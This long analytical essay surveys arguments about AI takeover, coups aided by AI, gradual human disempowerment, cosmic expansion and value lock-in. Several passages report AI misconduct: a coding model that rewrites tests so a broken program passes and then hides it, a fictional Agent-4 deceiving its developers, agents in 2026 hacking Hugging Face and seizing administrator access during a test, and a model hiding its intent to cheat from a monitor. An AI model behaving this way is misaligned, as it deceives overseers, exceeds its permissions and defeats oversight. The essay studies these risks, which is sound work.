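Suppose an AI would get some fraction of what it wants by cooperating, all of it by taking over, and nothing if it tried to take over and failed. It should try only if its chance of success is higher than that fraction. An AI that gets 90 percent of what it wants by cooperating would need a better than 90 percent chance, but one that gets only 2 percent should try even with a 3 percent chance, and nearly all such attempts would fail in public. A patient AI could wait for better odds, but not if its developers were about to replace it with a new model. So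 people would probably see some failed attempts before a successful one.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the goals would be wrong because developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Evolution similarly selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up liking sex and sweet food, and they now use contraceptives and artificial sweeteners. Soares gave the political scientist Yascha Mounk a more recent example. Some users ask a coding model to fix a program, and the model changes the tests so that the broken program passes. When they complain, it apologises, then does it again and conceals what it did.

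Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. That claim is much stronger than Bostrom's premises support. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the argument about power is conditional, so it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power or resist being stopped. For example, an AI whose only goal is to file a tax return by Friday gains little from seizing power. The best reply is that customers will pay most for AI that can run open-ended projects for months, and extra resources help with nearly all of those projects.

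The claim that an AI takeover would lead to human extinction also needs further support. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could spare the planet and give up very little, if it cared about people even slightly. But before it had industry elsewhere, it would have only the Earth's resources, and people might build a rival AI.

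### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, turns this argument into a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told the columnist Ross Douthat that it might take a year or less to go from systems much like today's to ones better than the best humans at everything. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its research, and in late 2027 its staff find evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is deceiving them. With a Chinese competitor only months behind, a small committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model.

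In the "race" ending, the company keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to the company. The successor is so useful that the government comes to trust it and, out of fear of China, lets it build robots and weapons. The American and Chinese AIs then agree to create a shared successor, and people mistake the agreement for a peace settlement. By 2030 this shared AI no longer needs humans, and it kills them with biological weapons.

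In the "slowdown" ending, the committee isolates Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and catches it lying. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains new models whose reasoning people can read. These models turn out to be aligned, and most people become very rich. Humanity avoids a takeover by AI, but the committee now directs a superintelligence that nobody else can check, so humanity depends on the good intentions of a handful of people.

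A story this detailed is almost certainly wrong in its details, and in the happier ending, researchers solve alignment within months. The story's most plausible feature may be that a few people make the decision in a hurry, with incomplete evidence, while worrying about a competitor.

### Christiano's lectures and the 2026 incidents

In his Toronto lectures in November 2026, Paul Christiano said he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that an American president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

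His account of the motive begins with current training methods, which reward models for scoring well and so tend to produce models that pursue high scores, sometimes by cheating. If a task is hard enough, it's easier for a model to take over the grading than to do the task. In his commentary, Mowshowitz argues that an AI that had seized control of its grading would then have to stop people from noticing and reversing it. That might mean compromising the whole company, and eventually anyone else who could interfere. He adds that the process could stop if the AI got its score and lost interest, if it judged the next step too risky, or if people noticed in time. Each of these seems quite likely in any one case, but with enough capable AIs at work, a single AI that none of them stopped could be enough for humans to lose control.

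The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 partly followed this pattern. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that the agents manipulated records, attacked Hugging Face and gained administrator access to the OpenAI system running the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google breached hundreds of corporate and government systems that year.

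These incidents are good evidence that AI agents will take control of systems they have no permission to touch if it helps with a task, and that they will do it in large groups. In 2014, Bostrom could only reason about such behaviour. The incidents aren't evidence that the agents wanted to rule anybody. Christiano says the agents in the Hugging Face attack lacked the ambition to take over fully and didn't see humans as obstacles to overcome. They were also taking a hacking test, so they were doing what the test asked, but in the wrong place. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano describes the harm as "very small-scale" but warns that more powerful systems behaving the same way might do irreversible harm.

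People discovered the attack and contained it. That is reassuring about those agents, but it is weak evidence about more capable ones, because nobody would record an incident if an AI hid successfully.

Christiano expects future systems to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and weapons design. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he suggests that within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. People would have to notice a problem before they could switch these systems off, and doing so might be hard. Sienicki and Sienicki note that copies may run in many places and that people may depend on the systems they need to stop.

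### Whether alignment methods are enough

If developers can reliably give AI the goals they intend, an AI has no reason to take over, and there is a decent case that they can. Today's models mostly do what users ask. They learned from human writing, so they understand human wishes far better than the machines in Bostrom's scenarios had to. Developers can test a model before release, read much of its reasoning and use other models to watch it. Engineers made aircraft safe by finding and fixing faults, without a complete theory, and AI developers might do the same.

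Christiano helped invent a training method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn higher ratings. He told BetaKit that the method was extremely hard to scale and would probably break down at some point. Raters can't judge work they don't understand, so training begins to reward work that merely looks good. Penalties can make this worse. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its written reasoning and kept cheating.

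The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence cannot be kept safe permanently. As *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs his reasoning from a podcast, guaranteeing its safety is like writing the most complex program ever made with no bugs, then keeping it free of bugs for a century while it rewrites itself. A guarantee is too high a standard, since nobody has one against nuclear war either. But small risks accumulate, so a 1 percent chance of disaster each year gives a 63 percent chance within a hundred years.

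Alignment researchers could build AI that is trustworthy enough to help align the next generation, which then helps align the one after. With this approach, they may not need a method that works forever. Each generation might align its successor better than the last did, or it might pass on a fault that no human can find.

The existing methods work fairly well on models whose mistakes people can detect and survive. A superintelligence might make mistakes that people could neither detect nor survive, and then they would not get a second attempt. Christiano, who runs a research group looking for an alternative, puts its chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50.

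### Seizing power without collaborators

Good alignment could increase the danger of a person seizing power, because an AI that does exactly what its owner wants will also help an owner who wants to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, a coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AI systems wouldn't face such refusals.

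They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or of a company could openly replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, which could pass it on as they helped build later ones, including models that run weapons. Or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself and so have better hackers, strategists and weapons designers than anyone else.

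Coups also become much easier to keep secret. Suppose a plot needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. The plot then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of staying secret. If AI replaces all but ten of them, the chance rises to about 90 percent.

Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. Whoever controlled those minds would no longer need other people.

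*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in writing about national rivalry, which holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence can easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The paper points out that this doctrine assumes the operators can keep superintelligence under control, which those who expect extinction deny. A would-be ruler therefore needs alignment to work. If it doesn't, he may complete his coup and then lose power to his own AI.

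### Rivals as a check on power

According to Koçak and colleagues, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that breakthroughs in AI spread through the industry too quickly for one actor to gain a lasting advantage. He also expects that people's own AI assistants would be at least as clever as a manipulative AI and would block it, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Courts, armies and newspapers could have their own AI too.

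Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI companies' security is so weak that a very powerful model might well leak or be stolen if its developers delayed releasing it. That would be bad for safety, but it would also make a monopoly hard to keep, which supports Christiano's view.

Whether the lead lasts depends on how fast AI improves itself. If a leader's progress suddenly becomes ten times as fast, a rival six months behind is behind by five years of progress at the old pace. With the 1.9-fold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic, the same gap amounts to less than a year of progress, and the rival may be speeding up too. So far the evidence fits LeCun's view better, but explosive progress in software could change that within months.

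His spam filter is a poor model for the worst cases, because a failure rate of one in a thousand is excellent for blocking spam but may be too high for stopping attacks on a power grid. Rival AIs check one another only if they have different interests and faults. If an army bought all its systems from one company, one hidden loyalty could affect them all. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems are rivals but still reach an agreement at humanity's expense.

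Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want the kind of balance that LeCun expects, but they don't think it will appear without deliberate effort. They recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect models for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities among several parties.

Evidence could help resolve at least part of the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy. Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a single podcast. LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today, and both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast new capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

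### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control without anyone seizing power. It argues that the economy, culture and the state have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to function. If AI replaces people in each, these institutions can drift away from human interests even if every AI does what its user asks.

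Companies pay workers because they need them, and make what people want because people have the money to buy it. If copies of AI systems drive wages down to the cost of running a computer, both reasons weaken. Suppose people's share of all income falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Most production would then serve other buyers, such as automated companies buying chips and electricity. People would also lose control of decisions. A company where a manager approves every contract will be slower than one that leaves contracts to AI, and may lose customers as a result. People might still own the companies, but they would have only loose control over them if they couldn't follow what the companies were doing.

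Culture has depended on people too, because beliefs and customs needed people to hold them and pass them on. Beliefs that ruined their followers had some tendency to die out, although plenty have lasted for centuries. If AI writes most of what people read and chooses what they see, a belief can spread because it holds attention, even if it harms the people who believe it. AI companions could have an even stronger influence. Someone whose closest friend is an AI may get most of their political opinions from it.

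States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so rulers have had practical reasons to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Officials can also leak documents or refuse unlawful orders. AI could do the work of all these people and watch the population more closely than any secret police force has.

People now use their influence in one area to protect themselves in another. They vote for laws that restrain companies, strike to put pressure on governments and use the press against both. As they lose influence in one area, they have less to use in the others. This loss could spread through steps that are all legal and popular. For example, automated companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules on AI-made media. That media would then shape what voters want, and voters might ask for even looser rules.

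### A state that lives on AI revenue

Suppose people in a small country pay $90 billion a year in taxes on their wages and purchases, while its AI companies pay $10 billion. If a general strike halves what people pay, the government loses 45 percent of its revenue, and ministers have to negotiate quickly.

Now suppose AI does nearly all the work, so people pay only $10 billion in taxes and the AI companies pay $450 billion. The same strike would cost the government about 1 percent of its revenue, and the factories would keep running.

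The reasons for public spending also change. If a year of college costs $10,000 and raises a worker's tax payments by $1,000 a year, the treasury recovers its money in ten years. If the graduate will never have a job, the treasury recovers nothing, but spending the same $10,000 on a power line for a data centre still brings in revenue. Ministers may go on funding colleges because voters want them or because they care about education, but the treasury will press them to fund the power line instead.

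The companies gain the bargaining power that people lose. If the largest AI company pays 40 percent of the AI taxes, it can threaten to move abroad and take $180 billion in revenue with it. A party could win an election by promising to restrict that company, then find that it couldn't afford to keep the promise.

Oil states are the closest precedent, and the evidence from them is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared many countries and found that oil wealth was generally associated with less democracy. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over long periods and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions could keep them if it set the rules for AI revenue before the money arrived. But even the richest oil state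 needs human soldiers, police and clerks, so oil is a milder test than AI would be.

### Damage that accumulates

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's account ends in collapse, whereas in Kulveit's the institutions keep working without people. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a single decisive catastrophe with smaller harms that build up and weaken society's ability to recover. Her "perfect storm" combines manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and lost trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights, none of which would destroy a civilisation on its own.

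Years of smaller harms could make a later attack more dangerous. Suppose that a cyberattack on the electricity supply leads to disaster only if the emergency services, the news media and the banks all fail as well. If each has a 5 percent chance of failing and they fail independently, all three fail in 1 attack out of 8,000. If smaller harms have raised each chance to 30 percent, all three fail in about 1 attack out of 37, so the same attack is more than 200 times as likely to end in disaster.

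### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the gradual accounts by Kulveit and Kasirzadeh treat people as onlookers, because they describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protests, strikes, new laws and political movements. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and to Hollywood writers, who won rules on the use of AI in 2023. He expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people whose jobs or independence it has taken. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths because their institutions differ.

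If enough people believe a forecast that AI will disempower humans, their reaction may prevent it. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of superhuman AI changes politics enough to redirect the development of AI. Small signs of this appeared in 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown and OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models.

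Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely, but people may resist and still lose, as the Luddites did. The writers won partly because studios couldn't make films without them, and gradual disempowerment removes that bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to contain any revolt, and their most extreme comparison likens humans to cattle on an industrial farm. Jedlička accepts that a suppressed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest broke out. Resistance therefore has a much better chance while employers and governments still need people, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

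### What the probabilities measure

Published probabilities differ widely, largely because they describe different events. The reference site Longterm Wiki and Fortune (2023) give Christiano's older estimates, and Infobae gives his estimates from September 2026. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* covers a forecasting tournament and a panel of 272 experts that researchers at MIT ran in late 2025.

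| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover, no deadline | none | 22 percent |
| Christiano, 2023 | AI takeover in which many or most humans die | none | 10 to 20 percent |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control within one year | none | 4 percent |
| Christiano, September 2026 | The same within three years | none | 15 percent |
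| Christiano, November 2026 | Loss of control within one year | allows for precautions that slow developers | nearer 10 percent than 1 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, no deadline | developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | about 50 percent |
| Hinton, September 2026 | Human extinction | none | 10 percent "not unreasonable" |
| Forecasting tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | none | about 3 percent |
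| MIT panel | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 24 risks | no extra safeguards | above 10 percent for 18 of them |

The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes Christiano's estimate look more exact than it was. On the podcast in November, he said the risk was more like 10 percent than 1 percent. In terms of ratios, anything above about 3 percent is closer to 10 than to 1, so his September estimate of 4 percent would also fit that description. His concern had clearly grown, though, since he had raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration from a half to two thirds.

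His other figures imply that he is very pessimistic about superintelligence itself. If nobody slows down, he puts the risk of losing control within a year at significantly above 10 percent, and the chance of superintelligence by then at one in three. If only superintelligence could take over, he must think it would do so more than 30 percent of the time.

The MIT panel's figures sound worse than they are, because the study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe and a single hurricane can do that much damage. Its result for the centralisation of power is more relevant here, since that risk stayed above 10 percent even after the experts allowed for affordable safeguards. The tournament's 3 percent came from specialists in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The tournament's superforecasters gave about 0.4 percent.

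Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that none of these numbers comes from a validated method, and that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of guesses. Christiano agrees with the first point and calls any such number a subjective opinion. But without a reliable number, governments have no grounds to assume the risk is small either. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the yearly chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about 1 in 10,000. Even if the true chance of losing control to AI in the coming year were a tenth of Christiano's September estimate, it would be about 40 times that limit.

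Hardly anyone has published a probability for gradual disempowerment. Such a forecast would be hard to score, because there might be no identifiable moment when people lost control.

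## How far such a civilisation could spread

Whoever ran civilisation after superintelligence, people or AI systems, would face the same physical limits on growth. The nearest is energy. The 19-trillion-fold gap between the power humanity uses (about 20 trillion watts) and the Sun's output (about 3.8 × 10^26 watts) could close quickly. If energy use multiplies by g every year, it reaches the Sun's whole output after

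ln(19 trillion) / ln(g) years

| Yearly growth | Years to match the sunlight reaching Earth | Years to match the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (g = 1.03) | 312 | 1,034 |
| 30 percent (g = 1.3) | 35 | 117 |
| Doubling (g = 2) | 13 | 44 |

The starting figure hardly matters. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts humanity's power use at 12 trillion watts, and starting from that figure adds only two years to the 117 years.

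Growth on Earth would reach a limit sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. If energy use grew by 30 percent a year and most of it came from fuel and reactors, within 17 years the waste heat would warm the planet about as much as today's greenhouse gases do. Heavy industry would then have to move into space.

Spreading to other stars wouldn't keep growth exponential, because nothing travels faster than light. The volume of space a civilisation can reach therefore grows at most with the cube of the time since it set out. If stars are evenly spread, its yearly growth rate can't exceed 3 divided by the number of years it has been travelling, which is 3 percent after a century and 0.3 percent after a millennium. Output could still grow if people got more from each joule, but even a thousandfold gain in efficiency allows only ten more doublings. Growth of 30 percent a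 year could therefore last a century or two at most.

### Taking Mercury apart

A civilisation would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors to use most of its output. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might do this and what it could then launch with the energy. They assumed that engineers will eventually be able to copy anything nature does, and that machines will be able to do any task without people. Because an acorn weighing as little as a gram can grow into a tree that makes more acorns, they thought a 30-gram machine could land on an asteroid and build a factory that makes more such machines.

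The project starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up rock and throw it into space, where factories turn it into collectors that orbit the Sun and beam power back for more digging. These collectors form a Dyson swarm, named after the physicist Freeman Dyson. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that a third of the captured sunlight reaches Mercury as usable power, that a tenth of this power lifts rock, that half the rock is usable, and that each batch takes five years to process. Under these assumptions, the digging speeds up as collectors are added, and Mercury is dismantled in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

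The heat involved makes that timetable hard to believe. Lifting the whole planet takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, and on these assumptions nine times as much energy goes into processing or is wasted. If most of that became heat on Mercury during the last four years, every square metre of the surface would have to shed over a billion watts, about twenty times as much as the Sun's surface does. A commenter on the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* thinks taking Mercury apart could take as little as four years, but admits to ignoring heat and suggests that using cold asteroids might avoid the problem.

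The swarm would need far less material than a whole planet, though. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the mirrors to be about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. An iron film of that thickness, surrounding the Sun at Mercury's distance, would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury and less than the asteroid belt. So a swarm looks physically possible, even if the 31-year timescale does not. Its builders would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth, which would otherwise freeze.

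### Six hours of sunlight

With the swarm in place, electromagnetic guns would fire probes directly at other galaxies. The probes would need fuel only to brake on arrival. The last column of the table shows how long the whole swarm would have to run to launch them all.

| Speed, as a share of light's | Braking rocket | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
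| 50 percent | fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80 percent | fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99 percent | antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

Armstrong and Sandberg would send two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest, because a speck of dust can destroy a fast probe. Each surviving probe would build its own swarm and launch probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations of machines could reach nearly every star. If the self-copying machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launches would take about 900 to 11,000 years of the swarm's output, which is still short compared with journeys of billions of years.

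Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw rock, sent a spacecraft at even a hundredth of the speed of light, or shown that one can keep working for a million years. *Self replicating probes in SETI* calls self-copying machines imminent and describes a way to print neural-network circuits from materials like those in asteroids, but this falls far short of a machine that finds and refines its own ore.

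Armstrong and Sandberg think their assumptions about rocket efficiency and the amount of dust are their weakest. If fission rockets were half as efficient as they assume, each probe would weigh about 9,600 tonnes instead of 35, because most of the fuel would be used to slow down the rest of the fuel. The launches would then take nearly six days of the swarm's output, which is still trivial. The dust matters more, because with ten times as much of it, hundreds of trillions of the fastest probes would have to set out for each of the furthest galaxies for one to arrive.

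### What the expansion of space puts out of reach

The space between groups of galaxies is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies recede faster and faster. Beyond a certain distance, a probe could never reach them, even at the speed of light. Ord puts that limit at galaxies now 16.5 billion light years away. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5 percent of those in the observable universe. According to *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

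A slower civilisation could reach far fewer galaxies, because volume depends on the cube of distance. At an average of a tenth of the speed of light, it could reach only a thousandth as many as at light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg's counts are lower than Ord's partly because their probes coast, and the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

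The number of galaxies a civilisation could reach shrinks slowly. Each year about three galaxies move permanently out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of those reachable now. Waiting a million years to set out would put 0.02 percent of them out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20 percent. After about 150 billion years, travellers from the Milky Way could reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity holds together with ours.

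All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Observations in 2024 and 2025 gave tentative evidence that it is weakening. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies a civilisation could reach.

### How many people could live there

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom used such quantities to estimate how many people could live. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and each second of delay in settling it would lose about 10^14 potential lives. With digital minds, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives a second.

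Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though those numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Delay would lose only a tiny part of the future that extinction would lose entirely, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Ord's later figures would justify waiting about 50 million years for the same reduction.

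Newberry, in *How many lives does the future hold*, points out that Bostrom's estimates concern how many people could exist, not how many we should expect. The conclusion also depends on counting it as a loss if possible people never exist. Someone who thinks morality is about making people happy, and that creating more happy people is not good in itself, can accept the astronomy and still reject the conclusion.

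### Why nobody else seems to have done it

If humans could settle other galaxies, older civilisations could have done the same, but astronomers have found no sign of any. Armstrong and Sandberg reversed their calculation to count the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They found about 2.6 million for probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of the speed of light.

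The simplest explanation for why we see no signs of other civilisations is that they are extremely rare. The lack of signs is also some evidence that settling other galaxies is harder in practice than in theory.

Hanson and three colleagues published the "grabby aliens" model in 2021 to explain the absence of visible aliens without assuming that expansion is difficult. If intelligent life has to pass through six unlikely steps, such as the origin of cells, the chance that a planet has completed them all grows roughly with the sixth power of time, so a planet that lasts twice as long has 64 times the chance. Most civilisations should then appear long after ours, around stars that burn for trillions of years. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a forum post about this kind of argument, places humans among the first 1 percent of civilisations like ours that will ever exist. Hanson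 explains this early date by proposing that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising.

These civilisations would be hard to see coming. Leaving aside the expansion of space, one that started a billion light years away and spread at 90 percent of light speed would be nine tenths of the way here by the time its first light reached us. Hanson and his colleagues estimated that such civilisations already hold 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and that each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, far fewer than Ord's 20 billion. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) found that almost any plausible sighting of such a civilisation would imply some limit on our own expansion.

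The model is based on very little data, since one of its main inputs is the date when a single species appeared. Humans may not be early if the small, dim stars that last longest can't support complex life.

Civilisations may choose not to expand. In John Smart's transcension hypothesis (2012), they turn inwards, packing their computing into ever denser spaces until they leave the visible universe. In the aestivation hypothesis, proposed by Sandberg, Armstrong and Milan Ćirković (2017), they are waiting for the universe to cool, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will approach 10^-30 degrees, and the same energy could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

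Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that computers can already dump their waste entropy into other matter as efficiently as they could later, so waiting gains nothing. Ord adds that hardware may not work reliably at such temperatures. Even a civilisation that wanted to wait would have a reason to occupy galaxies before they receded out of reach or somebody else used their fuel.

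Armstrong and Sandberg object that explanations of this kind must hold for every group in every civilisation. A single religious movement or band of fugitives could start an expansion, as could a government that sent police probes to stop the fugitives. This is a good objection for a universe full of independent civilisations, but it applies less well to our own future, because a single world authority could forbid all launches. Expansion would then depend only on what that authority wanted.

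### Keeping and sharing what people reach

Whoever reaches a star first might be able to keep it. They could use its whole energy output to build defences, while an attacker would have only what it could carry or fire across space. An attack on the Andromeda galaxy from here would also rely on information 2.5 million years old. But a one-kilogram projectile travelling at 99 percent of light speed would strike with the energy of about 130 megatons of TNT, and nobody knows whether the defenders would win.

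The first contest would be over the Sun's output. *How to make the future better* warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by grabbing unowned resources in the solar system. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming territory in space but doesn't clearly settle who owns resources mined there. An equal share for each person alive today would be about 2,300 times as much power from the Sun as all of humanity now uses, and about two of the reachable galaxies.

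AI 2040's *Plan A*, a set of recommendations from the AI Futures Project written as a story, has a supplement on governing space, which it classes as speculative analysis. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a LessWrong critique from July 2026, the supplement proposes distributing claims to space widely and letting people sell them, perhaps after a waiting period. The supplement also considers releasing the resources in stages, with 10 percent now, 10 percent in a century, 10 percent in a millennium and so on. In the story's epilogue, some people buy other people's galaxies, leaving an underclass that is permanent but rich by today's standards.

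The critic objects that someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one, so this inequality would be in years of life. He or she proposes shares that nobody can sell, like most pension rights, citing the Russians who sold their shares in state companies cheaply after the Soviet collapse. The proposal would also leave everything more than 1,000 light years away for later generations to allocate. A commenter replied that people could win these later allocations by copying themselves, which would also undermine elections among digital minds. The critic would count all of a person's copies as one person.

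Any such scheme needs an enforcer. A commenter on *On owning galaxies* doubts that whoever controlled the most powerful AI would respect other people's claims when he could take everything. Even an honest government would struggle to police colonies whose messages take thousands or millions of years to arrive. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg argued for agreeing on some rules while everyone still lives on or near one planet.

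Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops an idea from the AI 2040 supplement. Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent guard, stronger than anything the colony could build. The guard would leave the colonists to govern themselves but stop them from seizing other people's stars, creating suffering on a vast scale or running experiments that might destroy the universe. It would also put a copy of itself on every probe they launched. If all the guards shared one fault, every colony would be exposed to it, but varying their designs would make it more likely that at least one guard failed. Forethought would probably oppose the plan unless engineers could guarantee that the guards would enforce only those few rules, and no one can yet guarantee that for any AI system.

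## What could make the outcome permanent

Lock-in is a state in which nobody can change some feature of civilisation any more, such as its rulers or its values. A guard that enforced the same few rules among the stars for millions of years would be an extreme case. Many rulers have wanted their arrangements to last forever, and the reasons they failed suggest what superintelligence would have to change for lock-in to happen.

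### Why earlier regimes ended

Rulers die, and their successors want other things. Stalin died in March 1953, and within three years his successor was denouncing him to the Communist Party. Mary I of England had Protestants burned and made Catholic Mass compulsory, but a few years later her half-sister, Elizabeth I, outlawed it. Sometimes outsiders end a regime, as Vietnam's army did in 1979 when it drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia. Circumstances change too. English serfdom faded after the Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of the population, because lords then had to compete for the remaining peasants.

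It has been easier to destroy something permanently than to make it last. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill in Forethought's Better Futures series, gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. A papal crusade killed about 200,000 of them between 1209 and 1229, and by 1350 the sect was gone from Europe.

MacAskill thinks constant change in the past doesn't guarantee constant change in future. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows only that a long period of change can end, so he still has to explain what would end it.

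### An institution that doesn't age

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make the outcome permanent. They claim it would be technically feasible to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions out of AI systems that would competently pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

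MacAskill restates the argument as a series of steps. Suppose one power dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It puts that AI in charge of the police and the army, whose robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. It stores copies of the AI in several places, in case one is destroyed. The AIs doing the daily work will change as they learn, so the government periodically starts up the original AI to check that their goals still match its own. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

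Each part of the recipe deals with one of the old causes of failure. The AI doesn't age, and its successor is a copy rather than an heir with different ideas. Its soldiers don't mutiny. If it is the strongest power on Earth, outsiders can't remove it, and if it is much better than people at forecasting, it will foresee most floods, epidemics and inventions. Inventions might stop altogether once scientists had discovered nearly everything.

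All this depends on alignment, since an AI that only seems to care about the constitution will enforce something else. Showing that lock-in is feasible also falls well short of showing that it is likely. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case. He admitted that his treatment was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. Finnveden and colleagues have since written something closer to such a report, but nobody can test a claim about a million years.

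They also define lock-in more loosely than most readers would expect. A feature is locked in at a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before and much less uncertain afterwards. If the first country to build superintelligence ends up shaping everything that follows, the moment it wins counts as lock-in, even if its government later changes many times. The forum post *What is lock-in* quotes a narrower definition that Riedel had given a year earlier, which requires one AI to hold supreme power and never change its values.

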